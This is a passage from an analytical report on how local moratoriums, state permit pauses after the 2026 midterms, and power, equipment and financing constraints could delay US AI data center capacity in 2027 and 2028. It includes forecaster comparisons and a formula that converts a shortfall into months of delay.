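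CBRE's *State of the Market* also reports record figures. The largest US markets had 10.9 GW of data center space leased or available for lease, a third more than a year earlier, and another 7.5 GW under construction. CBRE and JLL both earn money from data center deals and so have reason to be upbeat, but both also report obstacles. CBRE describes completions in 2026 as limited compared with demand.

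Sightline's database also appears incomplete when compared with JLL's figures. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide in 2025, according to Axios, while JLL counted 9 GW in North America alone. Sightline tracks only sites above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024, which may explain much of the difference, but those limits make it a poor basis for a claim about half of all US capacity. Even Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record additions.

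Some capacity is clearly late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, though it had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). IREN, which sells AI cloud computing, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annual revenue back to 2027, according to *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (EconoTimes, 2026).

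Microsoft's phrase could refer to anything from a missing transformer to a stalled permit, so it isn't evidence for or against the effect of local opposition. The cut is also less than 3% of the year's budget. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

### Power, equipment, labor, chips and finance

The longest delay is often the wait for a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, far longer than construction takes. Many of the largest projects therefore plan on-site power, alone or combined with a grid connection. Wang found that projects planning on-site power made up less than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

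Developers that generate their own power still need transformers and other heavy electrical equipment. Transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, which cites Sightline data reported by Bloomberg. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* notes that batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but the building can't open without them.

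This shortage affects the largest companies least because they order equipment long before construction begins and can afford the deposits, which are commonly 10–15% of the price for on-site power systems. A small developer that orders a turbine or transformer only after its site is rezoned could wait longer for delivery than for a one-year moratorium to end.

Labor shortages are harder to measure because they show up as slow installation. DataOne, the builder of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius, promised the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The outer shell then went up fast, but installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than planned. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole phase took 10 to 11 months, which leaves another four or five months of delay from installation and testing. Some of that was probably due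 to inexperience, since DataOne had never built a data center in the United States.

New chips can delay a data center by changing the equipment it needs. Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to the AI cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, much of it at its campus in Denton, Texas. It said it missed that date partly because it had to redesign the infrastructure for Nvidia's GB200 chips. CBRE reports that converting an air-cooled data center to the liquid cooling these chips need can add more than six months.

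A chip shortage, by contrast, leaves finished buildings partly empty. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could become the main limit on AI computing in 2027 and 2028. If they are right, a tenant whose building opens six months late may lose very little computing, because it wouldn't have had the chips to fill the building.

Financing mainly affects developers whose tenants lack strong credit. JLL reports that lenders charge about two to three percentage points more when the tenant has no investment-grade credit rating than when it is a hyperscaler. On a $1 billion loan, that adds $20–30 million a year in interest. The extra interest may keep a project from starting, but it doesn't delay construction by a fixed number of months.

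### Proposals that were never likely to be built

Grid connection queues are the best evidence that many proposals aren't real. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis counted a terawatt of requests, about twice its December 2025 figure and more than anyone could build in a decade at close to the present pace. The firm classed 311 GW of data center demand in Texas as "phantom", nearly nine-tenths of what data centers had requested there by April.

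Applying for a grid connection has been cheap. A developer that wants to build 500 MW and applies at five sites adds 2,500 MW to the queue, and 2,000 MW of that will be withdrawn even if the project goes well. If a council refuses one of the five sites, a tracker can record 500 MW as cancelled even though the developer still builds 500 MW elsewhere.

Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests for grid connections. Senate Bill 6 requires developers to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept that the grid operator may cut their power in emergencies. Speculative filings slowed after that, according to SemiAnalysis, so a fall in proposals can be a sign that such rules are working.

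EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reports that 35% of announced US capacity will be built, according to an estimate based on thousands of planned facilities. Sightline's founders wrote in June that roughly half would never be built. That puts Sightline closer to SemiAnalysis than their disagreement about 2026 suggests.

These shares give a rough way to discount the cancellation totals. If a 300 MW proposal had a 35% chance of being built, cancelling it removes about 105 MW on average, and less if another project takes its customer. For a particular project, the discount could be far too large or too small. SemiAnalysis treats a proposal as serious once it has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. A proposal that a council refuses at the rezoning stage can already have land and power, in which case its cancellation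 is a real loss of planned capacity.

### How investors treated political risk

Axios reported in August that investors mostly treated local opposition as a problem that better public education could fix, and that shares in data center companies and their suppliers were rising. "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election," one Wall Street executive said. JLL said that month that lenders' terms depended on how creditworthy the tenant was.

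Microsoft warned shareholders in an October 2025 securities filing that its operating risks included "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent," according to Fortune (2026). Such filings list almost anything that could go wrong, so this one shows that Microsoft knew of the risk but not how large the company thought it was.

Technology shares had their worst day in a year on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction.

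Political risk had therefore become one of investors' main concerns, which it wasn't in August. We can't tell how much of the drop in share prices it caused, because all three worries pushed prices down on the same day. The timing suggests that the elections contributed, but investors were worried about what newly elected politicians might do. Most of the local moratoriums were already several months old, and share prices had kept rising through the summer, when towns passed them.

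### Dividing the blame when causes overlap

Oracle's delayed campus in New Mexico shows how hard it is to assign a delay to one cause. Davis and Olson attribute the late schedule of the $165 billion campus, Project Jupiter, to local opposition, permits and power supply together. Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of the delay. The pipeline that would supply the campus with gas needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). SemiAnalysis reconstructed what went wrong from the public filings:

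| Date | What happened | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | State regulators found that the two planned gas plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year; the applications asked for limits just under 250 | Power plant design |
| 20 March 2026 | The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land | Land rights |
| 23 March | Regulators moved the air permit decision from 22 April to 21 July and ordered a hearing | Public comments, and design changes that the applicant planned |
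| 13 April | FERC's staff objected to fast-track approval of the pipeline | No sign-off from the state's historic preservation office |
| 27 April | Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells | Air permit problems |
| 15 May | FERC began a full review, including other routes | Sign-off still missing |

The pipeline was supposed to be in service by 15 August 2026. FERC's full review led SemiAnalysis to forecast first power about two years later than it had before.

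Local opposition could account for anywhere from none of the delay to about two years of it. The step most clearly linked to opposition was the air permit decision, which was postponed by three months. But the campus couldn't have run its turbines or fuel cells without gas, so if the pipeline was going to be two years late anyway, the postponement didn't change the opening date. If opponents also helped persuade the Land Office to refuse the pipeline route, they could be responsible for most of the two years. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain why the office refused it.

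The general test is to ask when a project would have opened if nobody had opposed it. This test gives an odd answer when two causes would each delay the project to the same date. Suppose that local opposition delays a campus's rezoning until January 2028, construction takes two years after that, and the transformers won't arrive until January 2030. Removing the opposition or speeding up the transformers would still leave the campus opening in 2030. By this test, neither cause alone is responsible, although the campus would open earlier if both went away. A tracker of local opposition and a tracker of equipment shortages could each correctly count the whole delay.

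Local opposition and the other causes of delay can also make each other worse. CBRE reports that new power lines to data centers repeatedly run into problems with permits, planning and zoning, so some of what developers call grid delay is local opposition to the line. The air permit for on-site gas turbines can also give opponents another hearing. Helen Kou, who leads US power research at BloombergNEF, told Latitude Media that delays from opposition were cancelling out the time that new power arrangements should have saved.

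The cause of a delay is easiest to identify when a government order stops a project that was otherwise ready to move. SemiAnalysis attributes nearly 1 GW of delay to New York's pause on environmental permits, and in its moratorium audit it found 2.3 GW held up by local restrictions. Even these figures could overstate the effect on opening dates if some of the projects were also waiting for power.

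Local opposition was probably a minor cause of delay for capacity due in 2026, most of which already had land approvals. For developers choosing sites now, CBRE ranks local approval alongside power. Such a developer may wait longest for the council vote if it has already reserved its transformers and turbines.

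## What do the restrictions mean for US compute in 2027 and 2028?

Most of the data center capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so new restrictions can do little to delay it, but much of the capacity due in 2028 still needs permits. Two days before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues called 2027 "largely locked in" and 2028 "less secure". The bank Nomura took the same view the day after the vote, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).

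### How much capacity is due in 2027?

SemiAnalysis's figures for 2027 seem to conflict because they cover different areas. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW in the firm's top 20 states. Judging by the arithmetic, the 38 GW that Tom's Hardware compared with 2.3 GW of local delay is probably the forecast for the whole country, which would leave about 4 GW for the other 30 states. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 50 GW worldwide, about as much as the world had built up to 2024. If 38 GW is the national figure, the United States would account for roughly three-quarters of the worldwide total. However, the 38 GW and 33.8 GW figures appeared two weeks apart, and the firm may have revised its forecast in between.

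About 25 GW of the 33.8 GW was under construction at the start of November. The remaining 8.5 GW would have to go from empty sites to working data centers in 14 months to be ready by the end of 2027. Sightline estimates that a large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so some of this capacity will probably slip into 2028 even if no government interferes.

Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, is more skeptical. On the *All-In* podcast he called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW for 2027 too aggressive and guessed, on a "hunch", that about 25 GW would get built. The 43 GW appears to be a worldwide figure, so his 25 GW should be compared with SemiAnalysis's current 50 GW, not with the 38 GW for the United States.

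SemiAnalysis responded with images of 40 campuses that together have more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most are more than halfway built. If all 40 open on time, they will nearly reach Gerstner's total by themselves, and SemiAnalysis says it tracks several hundred other sites in advanced construction. Gerstner would be right only if a large share of this capacity opened late.

That could happen. An image taken from above can show that the cooling equipment is on the roof, but not how much of the electrical work inside is finished. At Nebius's New Jersey campus, most of the delay came after the shell was built. SemiAnalysis also points to almost $1 trillion in binding data center leases signed so far in 2026. The leases are good evidence that customers want the buildings, but not of when they will be ready.

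Goldman Sachs's capacity forecast is closer to Gerstner's, though its view of the politics is closer to that of SemiAnalysis. In a note of 4 October, the bank forecast that US capacity would grow by 26 GW in 2027, from 64 GW at the end of 2026 to 90 GW a year later, according to 央广网's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website. Goldman said the growing opposition had left the outlook to 2027 basically unchanged.

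Goldman revised its forecast more than "basically unchanged" suggests. It raised its forecast for the end of 2026 by 5 GW and cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by 5 GW, so the growth it expects during 2027 fell from 36 GW to 26 GW. Half of that drop is capacity Goldman now expects a year earlier, and the other half is capacity it no longer expects by the end of 2027. The article gives no reason for the cut, so it can't be attributed to local opposition.

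SemiAnalysis and Goldman differ by 12 GW on how much capacity the US will add in 2027, about five times the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay. The effect of the moratoriums will therefore be visible only in individual projects, not in the national total, even once the final 2027 figures are in.

### Why is 2028 more exposed?

Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of US net additions in 2028, and builders hadn't started on most of it by November. A campus that takes 18 months to build must break ground by the middle of 2027 to be finished by the end of 2028. Its developer needs the main permits in the first half of 2027, when new governors take office and state legislatures meet.

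The capacity is also concentrated in states that held elections. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 13 states with the largest additions planned for 2028, leaving out Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections in November. Those 13 states have 43.5 GW, or 70% of the national total. Texas alone has about 18 GW, close to 30% of the total. Ten of the 13 states elected a governor.

Goldman expects somewhat less growth. In a note of 24 November, three weeks after the midterms, it said that another 52 GW could come online in 2028, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). It still expected strong growth through 2028. Its main concern was that data centers would push demand for power and gas above its forecasts, and it thought policy changes after the elections could moderate that risk.

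| Forecaster | Area | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkin and colleagues | Top 20 states in 2027; whole US in 2028 | 33.8 GW | 62.2 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, via Tom's Hardware | Probably the whole US | 38 GW | Not given |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World | Over 50 GW | Not given |
| Gerstner | Probably the world | About 25 GW | Not given |
| Goldman Sachs, via 央广网 and Business Standard | US | 26 GW | 52 GW |

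Other analysts expect the elections to slow construction but give no figure. The day after the vote, CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reported this as the view on Wall Street. In *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Khanna (2026) expects the AI buildout to survive but become slower and more expensive.

### How long could Texas stop issuing permits?

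Before the election, Barkin and colleagues thought the biggest risk to their forecast was a prolonged freeze on Texas environmental permits. Governor Greg Abbott has since lifted that freeze, so the risk now is that a second one begins when Gina Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

The table gives an illustrative upper limit on the capacity that would be delayed past 2028 under the three endings that Barkin and colleagues considered before the election, and under what could still happen. It assumes that Texas's 18 GW would have opened evenly through 2028, that every project needs a permit the state has stopped issuing, and that no project has slack in its schedule. A six-month delay would therefore push only the campuses due in the second half of 2028 into 2029, which is 9 GW.

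| Scenario | Time without permits | Most that could slip from 2028 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the election* | | |
| Restart on 10 December 2026 | Just under 3 months | 4 GW |
| Freeze until the session ends | About 8 months | 12 GW |
| Freeze until new laws take effect | About 11 months | 17 GW |
| *After the November restart* | | |
| No second pause | About 2 months | 3 GW |
| Second pause, 19 January to 31 May | About 6 months in total | 9 GW |
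| Second pause, 19 January to 1 September | About 9 months in total | 14 GW |

The real figures should be lower, because many projects won't lose the full time. A project that gets its permits before the inauguration will lose only the first eight weeks. According to EconoTimes, CNBC reported that Hinojosa's pause would exempt projects already under construction. In August, in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources counted nearly $90 billion of data centers under construction in the state and presumed that the halt in approvals would have little effect on them.

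The exemption might not cover later phases of a campus where work has begun. This could matter more for 2028 than the end date does, because those phases may make up much of that year's capacity.

Projects that need a grid connection could wait longer than the table shows, because the November restart didn't clearly end Abbott's August hold on new connections. If Hinojosa kept that hold in place until September 2027, it would last about 13 months in total. Many of the largest projects plan to generate their own power, so environmental permits matter more for them.

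The wait could also be shorter. Barkin and colleagues thought a deal or a special session might end a freeze early. According to Mesa, Hinojosa's campaign called for a special session to repeal the industry's tax breaks. But a law passed in a special session wouldn't automatically reopen permitting. Hinojosa would still have to decide whether repealing the tax breaks provided enough protection for her to end the pause.

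### How much capacity did the elections expose?

Capacity is exposed if it is in a state that has paused approvals or may do so. As with the local moratoriums, only part of the exposed capacity will open late.

Barkin and colleagues estimated the exposed capacity for 2028 under two election outcomes. If a candidate who favored a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would fall to 5.7 GW. Some capacity would still be exposed, mainly because both nominees in Ohio and Oregon supported a pause.

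The election results were much closer to the high figure of roughly 30 GW. Texas has about 18 GW due in 2028, too much to have been included in the 5.7 GW, so Hinojosa's victory there raises the total to about 24 GW. Georgia, whose new governor also campaigned for a pause, would add more. The total can't exceed roughly 30 GW, because that figure assumed a win for every candidate who wanted a pause. By this rough calculation, the elections left between 24 and 30 GW exposed, or about 40–50% of what SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028.

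A separate figure leads to a similar estimate. Democrats took governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of the country's planned data center capacity, according to *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Those states include Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). If the same share applied to the 62.2 GW due in 2028, those states would account for 23 GW. This is a rough check, because the 37% isn't limited to projects due in 2028 and leaves out Oregon, which already had a Democratic governor.

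Much less than 24 GW will be late. SemiAnalysis's audit found that 11% of the capacity inside local moratoriums faced delay. At that rate, about 3 GW of the 24 GW would be late, but that is probably too low, because a state can stop projects at stages where a county's rezoning pause can't. The firm's post-election estimate of 5.8 GW, for capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, is a better guide. But news of it came out the day Abbott's office told regulators they could restart, so it probably didn't account for the end of the Texas freeze. It also leaves out the second half of 2028, when a pause in early 2027 would do the most damage.

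For now, a reasonable central guess is that state politics will delay about 6 GW of capacity. That figure could easily double if Hinojosa pauses permits until September, or shrink to almost nothing if she reaches an early deal with developers.

### How many months would a shortfall cost?

A gigawatt figure is hard to interpret while the industry is growing this fast. If capacity doubles every nine months, losing a tenth of a year's new capacity means companies would reach the capacity they had planned a few weeks late, whereas the same loss would be a serious setback in an industry that grows by 3% a year.

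To turn a shortfall into time, suppose that the amount of new computing added each year doubles every D months. If restrictions remove a fraction x of the additions, what remains is 1 − x of the planned amount. The industry would have been at that lower level s months earlier, where 2 to the power of −s/D equals 1 − x. Solving for s gives the setback:

s = D × log₂(1 / (1 − x))

Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling about every nine months. At that rate, losing 2.3 GW out of 38 GW, or 6%, would mean a delay of about 0.8 months. Losing 30%, roughly the effect of Texas adding nothing in 2028, would mean a delay of about 4.6 months.

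The result depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. Epoch AI's doubling time is for computing power, which grows faster than electricity use because each generation of chips does more work per watt. SemiAnalysis forecasts additions of 38 GW of electrical power in 2027 and 62.2 GW in 2028, which implies that additions double about every 17 months. Goldman's forecasts of 26 GW and 52 GW for the same years imply a doubling in 12 months.

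| Illustrative shortfall | D = 9 months | D = 12 months | D = 16.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2.3 GW of 38 GW) | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 12% (5.8 GW of about 50 GW) | 1.6 months | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 23% (14 GW of 62.2 GW) | 3.3 months | 4.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 30% (nearly all of Texas in 2028) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months | 8.7 months |

The second row uses SemiAnalysis's post-election estimate. The 50 GW is the average of its forecasts for 2027 and 2028, because the delayed capacity was due in the middle of that period. The third row shows the worst of the remaining Texas scenarios.

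The first column is the most relevant to an AI company, which cares about computing rather than megawatts. A construction firm or utility would look at the last two.

These numbers rest on assumptions that could be wrong. The calculation uses power as a stand-in for computing, but a campus that opens in late 2028 will probably hold newer chips than one that opened in January, so losing it would remove a larger share of computing than of power. The calculation also assumes that all the affected capacity was due in a single year. If the 2.3 GW is spread over 2027 and 2028, the loss in each year is smaller.

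The third assumption, that no other site replaces the lost capacity, probably overstates the setback, since a hyperscaler that can't open a campus in Texas will try to lease or build elsewhere, including abroad. The 2.3 GW is less than 5% of the 50 GW due worldwide in 2027, and measured against that total, the setback is about 0.6 months. Replacing capacity would be harder in 2028 if several large states paused approvals at the same time.

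The calculation also covers only new capacity. On Goldman's forecasts, the country would have a total of 142 GW at the end of 2028. If it lost 30% of that year's additions, it would have about 126 GW, or 11% less. Most of the missing capacity would only be delayed. If Texas started issuing permits again in September 2027, its delayed campuses would open in 2029 and the gap would shrink.

A delay of one to three months is small compared with the normal uncertainty in these forecasts. It could still matter to a company that has promised the capacity to a customer or is racing a competitor whose campus is in another state.

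### What are the hyperscalers planning to spend?

The hyperscalers have not made large cuts to their spending plans so far. Before the elections, Moody's forecast that the six biggest spenders would spend almost $1 trillion in 2027. The only cut since that forecast was a small one by Microsoft in October, which it blamed on late deliveries by other companies.

These figures are a poor guide to 2028 because near-term budgets pay mainly for chips and for buildings that already have permits. A company that expects trouble getting permits in 2028 might spend more now, for example by starting construction early to qualify for an exemption. SemiAnalysis finds that US hyperscalers are starting construction on more capacity than ever, and that two of them, which it doesn't name publicly, account for most of the increase.

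The companies' statements to investors about the restrictions are also dated. Microsoft warned shareholders in October 2025, before any state had acted, and towns have passed nearly all of the current moratoriums since then. The filings and earnings calls of early 2027 will be more informative, because the companies will know whether Texas has a second pause and will be giving guidance for a year in which that pause could affect them.

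### Who would run short first?

Neoclouds, firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, are probably the companies most at risk. They depend more on borrowed money than the hyperscalers do. James Sullivan, who co-heads global fundamental research at JPMorgan, told CNBC after the elections that the extra interest neoclouds pay had risen significantly, EconoTimes reports. If a building is delayed, the neocloud has to keep paying that interest while the building brings in no rent.

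A hyperscaler in the same position can cover the cost of the delay with income from its other businesses. JPMorgan Asset Management wrote in October that the stronger hyperscalers might gain if weaker firms cut back, by getting computing capacity more cheaply or buying assets. In that case, a shortage would hurt the industry as a whole but increase its largest companies' share of it.

Share prices on the day after the elections were consistent with this. CoreWeave fell by around 10%, while Microsoft and Amazon each rose by more than 6%. The chip makers Micron and Nvidia also fell, by 7% and about 3%, which would make sense if investors expected fewer new buildings to mean fewer chip sales. But this is only one day's trading, and the elections also changed control of Congress, so data centers can't explain all of these price changes.

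Even among neoclouds, the restrictions could help some companies and hurt others. Sullivan said that limited supply had made existing capacity "significantly more valuable". A neocloud with finished buildings could therefore raise its prices when it renews contracts. One that had promised customers space in an unfinished Texas campus could miss its deadlines.

AI developers that came late to Texas have more to lose. The Information's *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions* reports that SpaceX is behind OpenAI and others in the state. OpenAI's main Texas campus, in Abilene, is partly running and partly under construction. SpaceX's AI business was still exploring new sites there and looking at converting existing warehouses, according to Bickerton. But SpaceX already has an air permit for the gas plant for its Starbase data center, ahead of the inauguration.

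Customers would notice a shortage later, mostly through prices. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the capacity arriving in 2027 to make AI cheaper and make models improve faster. A shortage of data centers in 2028 would slow those gains, unless chips run short first.
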